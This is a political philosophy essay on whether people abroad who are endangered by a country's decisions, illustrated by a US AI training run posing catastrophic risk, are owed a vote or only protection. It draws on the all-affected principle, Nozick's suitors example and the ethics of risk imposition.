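# Are People Exposed to Foreign Risk Owed Protection or a Democratic Say?

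## What is the disagreement about?

Political philosophers disagree about what a country owes to foreigners whom its decisions put in danger. For example, a company in the United States might be training an AI system that could kill people everywhere if it failed badly enough. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took this kind of danger seriously. A schoolteacher in Ohio and a schoolteacher in Uruguay face the same risk, but only the one in Ohio can vote for the legislators who can decide whether the company may go ahead, and on what conditions. The Uruguayan teacher's government has no authority over the company and could not easily compensate for the damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes AI harms too large or too diffuse for any single state to judge and compensate.

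One answer is that people exposed to foreign risk are owed a say in the decisions that create it, meaning some power over the outcome. The other is that they are owed protection from the effects of those decisions. This disagreement is older than AI and begins with a gap in democratic theory.

### Why a people cannot vote on its own membership

Every democracy needs a *demos*, the body of people entitled to take part in its collective decisions, usually by voting. The boundary problem is to find the right rule for who belongs to the demos, which must be fixed before anyone votes. A vote can't settle the question, because that vote would need an electorate of its own. As Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, if a second democratic body chooses the members of the first, somebody must choose the members of the second, and so on without end.

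The difficulty is also practical. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius, 2018) gives the example of Northern Ireland. Voters there and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement by referendum, while the government in London acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have wanted a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either electorate a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats, and a prior referendum on who should vote would not have settled their disagreement, because they would have disagreed about who should vote in that one too.

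Letting each existing people define itself, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter proposed, would end the regress. Bauböck, in *A pluralist theory of citizenship*, recalls the American political scientist Robert Dahl's reply that a small ruling group voting among itself would then count as a democracy, however many of its subjects it excluded. Arrhenius instead treats membership as a matter for argument and evidence. Just as utilitarians do not use the utilitarian principle to work out what well-being is, democrats need not use a vote to decide who should vote.

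That stops the regress. It also means that American citizens need a principle to justify leaving out the Uruguayan schoolteacher, not merely the fact that they never voted to let her in.

### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

Dahl supplied the standard wording of the two leading principles for deciding who gets a democratic say. The all-affected principle, from *After the Revolution?* (1970), gives "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government" the right to take part in it. The all-subjected principle, from *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), includes in the demos "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association".

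The two principles give opposite answers in the case of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant that Sweden built on its south coast, within 40 kilometres of the whole of Copenhagen. According to Arrhenius, the Swedish people controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the site, the plant's upkeep or the eventual decision to close it, though they would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident. The all-affected principle gave them a claim to take part in those decisions, but the all-subjected principle, at least as ordinarily understood, did not, because Swedish law did not govern life in Copenhagen. The schoolteacher is in the same position as the Danes, except that the danger is not confined to people living nearby.

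Miller defends the narrower principle by arguing that a government that can force people to obey a wide range of laws both shapes their lives and threatens them with domination, meaning a power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives, whether or not anyone uses it. A vote gives them some defence against that power. Miller does not think that people face this threat merely because their interests are at stake.

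Even the narrower principle may include many foreigners. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism, piracy and counterfeiting the state's currency. If liability to prosecution is enough to make someone subject to the law, a great many foreigners are subject to American law and should vote on it, or at least on the laws in question. Miller replies that a purely hypothetical liability does not shape anybody's life. Goodin's argument would be of little use to the schoolteacher anyway, because the more cautious version would give her a vote on American counterfeiting law but not on AI. In the later *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) propose treating subjection as one way of being affected, which leads back to the broader principle.

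Dahl wrote only of governments. Fung and Gray (2024) explain in their survey of the field, *The All-Affected Principle*, that some later versions of the principle extend to companies, charities and even private individuals. The extension matters here because the company decides to train the system and the government decides whether to let it.

### Goodin's case for a nearly universal vote

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that anyone who accepts the all-affected principle has to accept far more than Danes voting on a Swedish reactor. The difficulty lies in deciding who counts as affected. Suppose the US Congress is about to vote on whether to license the training run. The schoolteacher will bear a new risk of death only if Congress agrees. If only people affected by the actual decision may vote, her right to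 vote depends on the result of that vote, and nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the votes have been counted.

So the vote has to include everyone whom any of the options would affect. Goodin extends this argument to the choice of options. Congress might have debated a subsidy for the company, a worldwide ban or fishing quotas, and each agenda would have affected different people. He concludes that the demos must include everyone whose interests would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Since nobody can say beforehand whom that leaves out, almost every decision would be open to a vote by nearly everyone.

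Goodin embraced the conclusion. Dahl had already glimpsed it, and Fung and Gray retell his story of a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections. Miller remarks that philosophers who go this far concede at once that nobody could put the idea into practice. In his 2024 chapter, Goodin is more modest about institutions and leaves room for a federal arrangement in which distant people vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them.

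Several writers have tried to keep the principle and avoid the conclusion. Arrhenius looks at how much people have at stake in the choice between the available options. If one policy gives group X a gain of 10 and group Y a loss of 10, and the other gives X a gain of 5 and leaves Y at zero, then Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, and this is clear before anyone votes. People with nothing at stake get no say, and those who face a small probability of harm get only a little influence. Owen's *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) also defends a version limited to those actually affected. Bauböck thinks Goodin has assumed what he needed to prove. In Bauböck's view, only members of a demos have a legitimate interest in setting its agenda, so counting everybody's interest in the agenda takes a worldwide demos for granted.

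Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a middle course, which counts those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with Goodin about which reading of the principle is coherent, but concludes that on this reading the principle cannot tell us where to draw the boundary, which was its purpose.

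The repairs work well enough for school curricula and bus routes, but they change almost nothing for the schoolteacher. A system that could kill people everywhere puts her life at stake on both Arrhenius's version and Goodin's, as much as it does the life of her counterpart in Ohio. She also passes Hultin Rosenberg's test if the danger is foreseeable and Washington can avert it. So even if Goodin is wrong about votes on everything, the all-affected principle gives her a strong claim to influence decisions about such a system. Anyone who wants to deny her a vote has to argue, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did in 1974, that a decision can gravely affect people without giving them any right to help make it.

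### What an exposed person might claim

Decision-makers can deny someone a vote and still take her interests into account. Miller quotes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, who writes that a right to just treatment by other groups "is quite different from being entitled to participate" in their decisions. Miller himself holds that people whose interests are at stake can generally demand that decision-makers give those interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case in a consultation, and in fewer cases still they may have a right to join the body that decides.

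In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political philosopher Anna Stilz makes a similar distinction, using two terms that recur throughout this debate. A decision has *substantive justification* when it strikes a fair balance among the interests of everyone affected, whoever makes it. *Procedural justification* requires more, namely that the people affected have some institutional influence over the decision, such as a vote. Stilz illustrates the difference with a benevolent monarch who considers his subjects' interests, allows them advocates and lets them plead their case, but gives them no power over what he decides.

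The schoolteacher could make many claims that fall short of citizenship. Here they are, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the protection view's answer to each.

| Claim | What she would get | Does the protection view grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration | Those who decide weigh her safety along with American interests | Yes |
| Reasons | They explain, to her as well as to Americans, why they think the risk acceptable | Yes |
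| Information | She can find out what the danger is and what the company is doing about it | Yes |
| A hearing | She, or someone acting for her, can speak before the decision | Yes |
| Legal protection | Enforceable rules limit the risk that the company may create | Yes |
| Redress | Those responsible repair the harm or compensate her for it | Yes |
| A power to contest | She can challenge the decision before a court or regulator, which can make the decision-makers answer | Yes |
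| A vote | She has a share in choosing the policy, or the people who make it | No |
| Full membership | She joins the demos, with a citizen's part in setting its agenda | No |

The order is only approximate. Someone can have a right to compensation without having had a right to a hearing, and a strict safety law may be worth more to her than a long consultation. Some people who would deny foreigners a vote would also deny them some of the rights listed above it. Bauböck, for instance, argues that affected foreigners should be heard before a decision and given a justification for it, but that only those subject to a government's coercion should have the power to contest its decisions. Under the strongest form of the protection view, people who are merely exposed to the risk should have that power too.

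Legal protection is perhaps the most familiar item on the list. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state's duty to protect life extends to people abroad when AI developed on its territory threatens them. If that is right, the schoolteacher has a claim against the United States that doesn't involve voting.

The line between contesting and voting is the hardest to maintain. Stilz imagines an international commission that would hear representatives of the people affected by cross-border pollution and let them appeal its verdicts, but give them no direct influence over the decision. But if the schoolteacher's complaint can lead a court to halt the training run, she surely has some effect on the outcome. She differs from a voter because she must show that the company or the government has broken a standard, and somebody else judges whether she has. A voter needs no such grounds.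 The schoolteacher in Ohio may oppose the run because she thinks the safety rules are too lax, or because she would rather live in a world without such machines, and her vote counts the same either way.

Part of the dispute is about words, since not all supporters of the all-affected principle demand votes. Arrhenius counts a veto, a right to make proposals and a part in deliberations as forms of influence, and thinks that different stakes call for different forms. Fung and Gray mention a weaker form, a legal duty on decision-makers to review the effects of what they do. Someone who asked only for that review would not disagree with the protection view. The real disagreement is between the protection view and the inclusion view, which is that serious exposure entitles a person to some share in the power to decide.

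The protection view, by contrast, holds that people whom a foreign decision exposes to serious risk can demand that those responsible keep the danger within justifiable limits, give reasons, answer complaints and remedy any harm. They cannot demand a vote on the decision or membership in the demos that makes it. On this view, if those responsible do all this for the schoolteacher, leaving her off the electoral roll does not wrong her.

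Miller and Stilz both come close to this position but do not fully accept it. Miller allows that some people's interests are weighty enough to give them a place in the deciding body, though he thinks the all-subjected principle usually identifies those cases better. Stilz doubts that a global democracy would now produce fairer decisions than courts or regulators, but she leaves open whether respect for people as equals might require one anyway.

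## Why would being put at risk not entitle someone to a vote?

The best-known objection to the all-affected principle comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. In a passage that Stilz quotes, Nozick imagines four men who all propose to the same woman. Her decision will matter a great deal to each of them, and to anyone else who had hoped to marry one of the four. The example is meant to show that being affected by her decision does not entitle the men to vote on whom she marries.

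A woman's suitors have a lot at stake in whom she marries but no say in it, and hardly anyone would think that this wrongs them. Nozick's explanation is that some ways of affecting other people, even deeply, are "within the rights of the affecter".

### From the suitors to a dilemma

Opponents of the all-affected principle can build a general argument on this. Any decision that affects other people either is within the decision-maker's rights or violates someone else's rights.

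1. Suppose it is within her rights. Then the people it affects have no claim to take part, since such a claim would let them stop her from doing what she has a right to do.
2. Suppose it violates somebody's rights. Then she must not do it, and a majority vote in favour would not make it permissible.
3. So in neither case does anyone have a claim to vote just because the decision affects them.

According to this argument, being put at risk by the American company's training run doesn't entitle the schoolteacher in Uruguay to a vote. If the run is safe enough to be permissible, the company doesn't need her permission. If it would put her life in unacceptable danger, she needs somebody to stop the company rather than a vote, because the approval of every voter in Ohio or Uruguay would not make the run acceptable. In both cases, what matters is whether the company respects her rights, as the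 protection view requires.

Apart from rights that people specially acquire, Nozick recognised only rights against force, fraud and similar wrongs, so he would have held that people are within their rights to make a great many harmful decisions. But the dilemma doesn't depend on how few rights he recognised. Someone who also believes in a right to clean air or to a fair chance of an education can accept the same argument and count more decisions as violations.

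### Candidates, bidders and rejected applicants

The marriage example may work only because marriage is unusually private, so later writers have looked for cases inside institutions. Miller points to job candidates, who often care more about an appointment than anyone on the selection committee does. The committee should consider each candidate on their merits, but it should not invite them to join the committee. Similarly, employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help award it, even though their livelihoods may depend on the result.

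Stilz also gives the example of Harvard, which rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and faculty. If Harvard had given them all a vote on admissions, they would probably have voted themselves in, and the university would have found it very hard to keep educating anyone.

These institutions don't have unlimited discretion. Harvard may not reject applicants because of their race, religion or sex. An applicant rejected on those grounds would have a serious complaint and could demand a fair decision, but not a seat on the admissions committee. Stilz treats families the same way. Pensioners have an interest in the future earnings of other people's children, because those earnings will help pay for their pensions. Society can protect that interest by requiring parents to educate their children, without having to ask pensioners whether a particular child should learn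 the piano or computer programming.

Stilz then moves from families and universities to political communities, a step the protection view needs. Suppose the Navajo Nation is deciding whether its elementary schools should teach in English or in Navajo. The decision affects textbook salesmen and English teachers who are not members, some perhaps severely. Stilz thinks the Navajo alone should still make it. If that is right, a self-governing people can have something like the woman's right to choose for herself, and outsiders cannot claim a share in its decisions merely because they are affected.

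Some defenders of the all-affected principle would say that job candidates do have influence, because they send in their credentials and make their case at interview. Miller replies that this changes the meaning of "influence". People can have that sort of influence without taking any part in the decision, so a principle that required only this would no longer conflict with the protection view.

### Just treatment without participation

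The suitors still have some claims on the woman. Stilz thinks she ought to consider their interests and turn them down with sensitivity to their feelings, but they can't claim a share in the decision.

Miller takes this distinction between just treatment and participation from *Should Expatriates Vote?*, where López-Guerra (2005) argued that letting citizens who live abroad keep the vote is incompatible with democratic ideals. An emigrant may have elderly parents and a house in her old country, and its government ought not to ignore them. On López-Guerra's distinction, she can insist on that without having a vote there.

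Miller cites the political theorist Ludvig Beckman on the demand for due consideration, and Ben Saunders and David Owen on participation being only one way of securing it. Miller himself asks why anyone would think that having interests at stake entitles a person to take part, and he finds two possible reasons. The first is that taking part will get her a better result. But a minority can take part and still lose, and where a decision ought to be impartial, as in an appointment, including the people with the most to gain would undermine its impartiality. The second is that nobody may impose a decision on people without first justifying it to them in a procedure they can join. Miller doubts that having interests at stake is enough to create so strong a requirement.

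Owen reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* rejects Nozick's dismissal of the all-affected principle, then examines two arguments for using the principle to decide who belongs in the demos. One appeals to the way people's interests are interlinked, the other to the need to keep track of power. Owen finds that both arguments show only that those who decide owe a justification to everyone affected, not that they all belong in the demos.

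Owen's account only partly supports the protection view. He holds that affected people belong to the "pre-political" demos that decides whether to set up a common political authority. Once that authority exists, the narrower all-subjected principle determines who may vote in it. Applied to AI, this would deny the schoolteacher a vote for Congress, but it might well give her a say in whether to create a shared global regulator for dangerous systems.

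Stilz's distinction between substantive and procedural justification helps to show how much the two sides have in common. Almost every moral theory requires substantive justification, since even one that includes only duties not to injure people requires decision-makers to consider those they might injure. So proving that the schoolteacher's interests count does little to support the inclusion view. Its supporters must show that the schoolteacher is also owed procedural justification, in the form of institutional influence.

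Stilz is unconvinced by two arguments for giving people a vote on decisions that put them at risk. The first is that giving people influence leads to fairer decisions. She replies that it only sometimes does, depending on what voters know and whom they care about. The second is that people govern their own lives only if they share in the decisions that shape them. She replies that in a global democracy seven billion other people would also have votes, and one vote among so many gives nobody control over anything. She compares it to a large group of friends deciding by majority vote what each of them will eat for dinner, which leaves each diner less free than if she ordered her own meal.

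The comparison counts against the claim that a vote amounts to control. But by the same reasoning, the schoolteacher in Ohio has no control either, because her vote can't swing a national election. Stilz accepts this, and argues that self-government consists in citizens' shared commitment to a political enterprise and to the way it runs. That explains how an American might regard a decision by Congress as partly her own even when she opposed it. The explanation doesn't extend to the Uruguayan, who has neither a vote nor any part in the enterprise.

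### Who decides, how, and what

The political theorist Laura Valentini gives a more general account of where the all-affected principle goes wrong. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. For example, if Marc is giving money to charity, he should be the one to choose the charity, because it is his money. He should compare how important each charity's goals are and how effectively it pursues them. And he should end up choosing one of the deserving charities, not a corrupt or inefficient one. A right answer to one question doesn't guarantee a right answer to the others. The proper committee can follow the proper procedure and still hire someone who disappoints.

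Valentini thinks that supporters of the all-affected principle have mostly mistaken a reason to consider affected people's interests when making a decision for a reason to let those people help make it. Even the requirement to consider their interests has exceptions. A hiring committee, for example, must treat candidates fairly and professionally, but it should not appoint someone because she needs the job most.

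Valentini argues that who should decide depends on the purpose of the practice in question and on what is feasible. She thinks the case for democracy depends on these things too. Values such as equality, stability and respect for basic rights can justify universal suffrage and majority voting in the right circumstances. On this view, it is a mistake to start by asking which electorate would be most democratic.

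Valentini tests the idea on her own reactions to two votes in 2016. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could vote in neither the referendum on leaving the European Union nor the American presidential election. Both exclusions troubled her, but the British one troubled her considerably more. Yet she thought the American election probably mattered more to her. She could escape the effects of Brexit by moving back to the continent, as she eventually did, but she doubted that anyone could escape the effects of Donald Trump's presidency. If stakes determined who should vote, she should have felt more aggrieved about the American election, or at least equally so.

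She thinks being subject to a country's laws doesn't explain the difference much better. She could be punished for stealing in the United States, just as she could in Britain, and she was very unlikely to steal in either place. She doesn't think her closer attachment to Britain explains it either, since she didn't mind being unable to vote in ordinary British elections.

Valentini offers two other explanations. The first is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote in the referendum, whereas giving a vote to everyone affected by an American election would be completely impractical. The second is that European residents had moved to Britain believing that its EU membership guaranteed their rights there, so the referendum let one party to an implicit contract change the terms without consulting the other. She admits that the second explanation is disputable, because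 every member state had always had the right to leave.

One person's feelings about two elections are weak evidence, and Valentini presents them only as provisional data. Still, they illustrate the protection view's claim that the size of someone's stake need not determine whether leaving her out wrongs her. The appeal to feasibility helps that view less. If the United States did not wrong Valentini because it could not have included her, then her exclusion might have been wrong had inclusion been possible. The protection view makes the stronger claim that people exposed to foreign risk have no right to a vote even where somebody could easily arrange one.

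### Can the all-affected principle survive the suitors?

The simplest defence is to restrict the principle to matters that people ought to decide collectively, which excludes whom to marry. Goodin makes the same point slightly differently, saying that the principle tells us who should vote once voting is the right way to decide. If it tells us only that, the suitors are no counterexample, because nobody should settle a marriage by voting.

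Stilz considers this restriction ad hoc. She asks why a political community can't have the right to decide without outsiders if a university can. And once a theorist has worked out which decisions belong to which people, the all-affected principle seems to add little. Valentini adds that the restricted principle still gives odd results. In some universities the whole department appoints a new lecturer, in others a small committee does, and in others the committee includes outside experts. All of these arrangements seem reasonable, but only the first fits comfortably with the idea that everyone affected should have a say.

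But Goodin's remark has more force in the schoolteacher's case than in the suitors'. American legislators are going to vote on whether the training run may go ahead, so we need not ask whether voting is an acceptable way to decide. The open question is whether they may vote on behalf of Americans alone. The Navajo example suggests that a people can sometimes vote without the outsiders whom its decision affects, but that may not hold when the decision endangers the outsiders' lives.

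A second defence is to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proposed this as a replacement for equal votes in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that equal votes show people little respect when some have far more to lose, because people who are barely affected can then outvote those who are seriously affected. They also prove a result about choices between two options. Suppose each person's vote is weighted by how much the choice matters to their interests, with gains counting for more when the person is badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests better, the winner will be the option that does more good overall, with the same extra weight for the worse off.

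Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate the appeal of weighting votes by stakes with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If votes are equal, every proposal fails by two to one, so each person loses on the issue that matters most to them. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three proposals pass.

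Weighting votes by stakes would give the woman a larger vote than any one suitor, but the suitors could still outvote her together. Suppose she wants to stay single, and the four suitors propose to draw lots for her. If her stake is 10 and each of theirs is 3, they win by 12 to 10. Stilz also doubts that the suitors should have even a small vote. Angell and Huseby don't try to answer this kind of objection, because they assume that the all-affected principle is plausible and ask how it should weight votes. They do say that nobody should sacrifice some people's vital interests for the benefit of others, barring extreme cases. This limits what voters may decide, and the protection view relies on limits of the same kind.

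Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theory of individual rights could help them with some cases. In their view, such rights typically protect choices in which only one person has a stake, such as what to think or where to live, and so already follow from their principle of proportionality. This fits dangerous activities much better than marriage, where the suitors plainly do have a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that people's freedom to act as they like shrinks when their actions are likely to harm others, for example by polluting. They also think that so many decisions now have worldwide consequences that their principle "cries out for" some kind of world government.

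Carens gives another response in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), agreeing that only the woman may decide whom to marry but pointing out that American law and custom had already limited her choice. When Nozick was writing, she could not have married another woman, because democratic legislatures had ruled that out, and she faced legal and social penalties if she stayed single. So the rights Nozick started from partly resulted from collective decisions in which some people had a say.

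Carens's reply can also support the protection view. He argues that it is not enough to ask who should decide, because some options should be ruled out whoever decides. For example, he holds that a state may not strip temporary migrant workers of basic rights, even if they would agree to it to gain admission. "Desperate people will agree to almost anything", he writes. Poor countries might similarly accept a dangerous foreign project in return for money, and a vote in favour would not show that the project was just.

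### Does the dilemma work for risk?

The examples are persuasive because most of us already think the chooser may make these choices, but for the same reason they prove less than they seem to. They refute the claim that being affected in any way is enough to give someone a vote. But none of the suitors, candidates or applicants is in danger, so the examples don't show that exposure to serious danger is not enough.

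In one respect, the suitors' case supports the people put at risk. Letting the suitors vote seems outrageous, surely because they would be taking control of the woman's own life and body. When a company's training run could kill people abroad, the schoolteacher's life is at stake and other people control it. She resembles the woman more than the suitors, because she only wants a stranger not to kill her and isn't claiming anything that belongs to somebody else.

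Miller excludes job candidates because they would bias a decision that ought to be impartial, but this reason doesn't easily apply to people put at risk either. They would be biased in favour of safety, but the company's shareholders would be biased in favour of profit, and American voters might be biased in favour of the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. If partiality disqualifies the people in danger, it should disqualify the people who stand to benefit too, and Congress would have to hand the decision to somebody else.

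A more careful version of the all-affected principle might therefore exclude the disappointed altogether. In his critique, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Eerik Lagerspetz takes it as clear that only harms could give people a right to participate, but he warns that defining harm raises the same difficulties that have long troubled John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. The definition has to exclude trivial harms, for instance, and the distress of a religious fundamentalist who dislikes what the neighbours do in private. A chance of being killed passes any such test. It also partly answers Miklósi's complaint, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, that arguments for global democracy leave it unclear what is supposed to be wrong with being affected. The wrong in the schoolteacher's case is fairly clear, since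 strangers are putting her life at risk.

Defenders of the protection view can reply that if the gamble violates her rights, the second half of the dilemma applies, and the company must not take it however anyone votes. This reply is convincing at the extremes. No electorate could authorise a training run with an even chance of killing everyone, and it would be unreasonable to demand a worldwide vote on one that posed almost no risk.

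Most risky activities lie somewhere in between. A driver who passes a school at 20 miles an hour puts the children in a little danger but wrongs nobody, while at 80 she wrongs them even if she hits no one. There must be a limit between the two speeds, and until somebody sets it, we can't tell whether a driver doing 35 is acting within her rights. The dilemma can't be used to sort decisions into the permissible and the forbidden until that limit is set, and Nozick's example doesn't show who should set it. The training run raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and whether the answer depends on how much good the system would do.

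Fung and Gray describe a case that shows how hard the sorting can be. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate, some escape flooding, and some suffer worse storms. Fung and Gray ask us to suppose that the United States is well governed and that its people support the scheme because they expect to gain from it. It is hard to tell the people in the path of the storms that the billionaire is acting within his rights. It is almost as hard to say that the scheme is simply forbidden, when stopping it would leave other people flooded. Someone has to weigh these effects against each other, and American voters don't seem to be the only people with a claim to do it.

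A further problem with the first half of the dilemma is that an option can be permissible even when one person may not choose it alone. Suppose that two sisters own a house and one of them wants to paint the door green. She would violate no one's rights by painting the door green on a house of her own, but she may not paint this one without asking her sister. In Valentini's terms, whether the option is permissible concerns what to decide, and whether she may choose it alone concerns who decides. If "within her rights" means only that the option is permissible, it doesn't follow that nobody else has a claim to take part. If it means that she may choose alone, that does follow, but only because the argument has assumed it. The assumption is harmless in the case of the suitors, since everyone accepts that the woman may choose alone. But the dispute here is about whether the American people may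 choose alone how much danger to impose on Uruguayans. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter by Mark Warren, notes that a decision one country makes democratically can feel like tyranny in another.

Stilz recognizes part of this problem. She imagines an opponent who agrees that individuals and peoples should have rights to decide some things for themselves, but asks who has the authority to say which things, and suggests that perhaps everyone affected should decide that together. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has similarly argued that the self-determination of separate peoples derives from that of a single global demos. Stilz answers that no procedure has unlimited authority. A global majority that abolished freedom of conscience, or merged the Navajo into a larger state against their will, would give its victims no reason to obey.

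That is a good reason to put some questions beyond any vote, but a much weaker reason to exclude people from votes on questions that remain open. The level of risk that a country may impose on its neighbours is not on Stilz's list of core rights, understandably, since reasonable people disagree about it. She also does not claim that a state may set the level as it pleases. She holds that a people has no right to make decisions that significantly harm others, and she would have international courts or oversight bodies regulate such decisions.

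Valentini discusses a related objection about coercion. When people reasonably disagree about what their rights are, somebody has to settle the matter, and one might think that those against whom the state will enforce the answer should help settle it. She replies that a minority hardly keeps its autonomy by voting and losing. She suggests that participation mainly expresses people's equal status and gives them a sense that the decision is theirs, and that these are only two of the values that matter. The reply is fair, but it changes the argument by treating the choice of who decides as a matter of weighing equal status against stability, basic rights and other values, whereas the woman may turn down a suitor without any such weighing.

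So the defender of the protection view needs a further argument to show that somebody else may set the limit on the danger to the schoolteacher, provided they set it fairly, and that she has no claim to share in setting it. Nozick's dilemma can't show this, because it arises only once the limit is in place.

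## What are people owed when others put them at risk?

Whoever sets the limit on the danger to the schoolteacher should be able to justify it to her. Philosophers who work on the ethics of risk have long argued about what such a justification must include, usually with drivers, vaccines and radiation in mind. The protection view depends on their work, because anyone who denies her a vote must say what she can demand instead.

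### Harm and the risk of harm

Suppose the American company finishes its training run and nothing goes wrong. If the schoolteacher has only a right not to be harmed, the company has respected that right, however reckless the run was.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists preparing the first nuclear test in July 1945 could not quite rule out that the explosion would set off a reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, though their report closed by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know it then. If people have a right only against harm, nobody had grounds to complain about that gamble.

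Many philosophers therefore accept a further right against being put at risk, according to *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition*. If someone points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he surely wrongs her even if the gun doesn't fire. A right that applied only after an injury would also be a poor guide to action, since nobody knows when deciding what to do whether an injury will follow.

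It is harder to explain what is bad about a risk that never causes harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Someone who hides traps in a field takes away safe ways of crossing it, even from a walker who misses them all, and so interferes with her freedom to run her own life. The comparison fits local dangers best. The schoolteacher can't avoid the training run by going elsewhere, and unless it killed her, her life would be the same with or without it. Perhaps the run takes only one option from her, but that option, a life that doesn't depend on the company's luck, is an important one.

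The usual objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid nearly everything, since every car journey endangers somebody. Nozick admitted that risk posed serious problems for theories of natural rights like his own. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies to the objection. The first is that risks below some threshold violate nobody's rights, and the second is that rights are not absolute.

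McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, takes the second approach, using an argument from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose you are away on holiday and your neighbour suddenly needs a little of a drug in your cupboard to stay alive. She may take it, but she then owes you compensation, which she wouldn't if the drug were not yours. So she has infringed your right, but permissibly, because the good she does far outweighs the burden on you. If you had needed the drug to save your own life, she would have had to leave it.

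To extend this to risk, McCarthy measures how much a risk burdens someone by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is then as much of a burden as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good it takes to justify imposing it. Ordinary driving needs very little. Speeding needs more, such as getting a critically injured passenger to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so great a burden that normally no amount of good would be enough.

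McCarthy discusses an apparent counterexample to the scale. A man who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death, which seems permissible. But suppose he got the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, using a gun with a million chambers and one bullet. Jones's risk would also be the same, yet many people would find the game impermissible. McCarthy suggests they are reacting to the man's intentions, which a theory of rights can take into account.

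*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* instead separates an action's risk as measured by probability from its risk as measured by what normally happens. One could then say that a fatal crash on a Sunday drive would be abnormal and need explaining, perhaps by a burst tyre, whereas a death from the million-chamber gun would need no such explanation, because one chamber was loaded.

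The AI researcher Stuart Russell has also used this image, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth (Fortune, 2026). On McCarthy's account, the companies look more like the Sunday driver, since they don't intend to kill anyone. On the other account, they may be closer to the man with the gun. If a powerful system whose makers did not understand it did something terrible that they hadn't expected, the harm could be explained without a separate mishap like the driver's burst tyre.

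McCarthy's scale mostly leaves open who should receive the good that justifies a risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a stricter test: exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving passes reasonably well, since most people endangered by cars also travel in them, or at least eat food delivered by lorry. The training run would pass only if the schoolteacher also stood to gain, for instance through better medicine. It would fail if the company kept the profits in California while exposing the whole world to the danger.

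### Why not ask everyone?

Doctors deal with risk more simply, by asking the patient. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Just before GPT-5's release, Häggström remarked that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by contrast, had asked very few, if any, of the other eight billion people at risk.

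But informed consent is harder to apply to eight billion people than to three passengers. Häggström, following Hansson, argues that if every affected person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. Hansson thinks that if people can't individually refuse, what they have given shouldn't be called "informed consent".

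A rule of unanimous consent would in practice be a ban, even if the veto applied only to projects that might kill everyone and not to roads or hospitals. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would refuse, and a single refusal would stop a system that might have cured people who had agreed to it. A ban may be the right policy, but the case for it would have to rest on the danger.

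Campaigners against superintelligence, AI that can outperform people at almost every mental task, often say that nobody should build it without humanity's consent. Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that prominent researchers consider its development impermissible without "explicit humanity-wide consent", but the two works cited for this claim contain a different demand.

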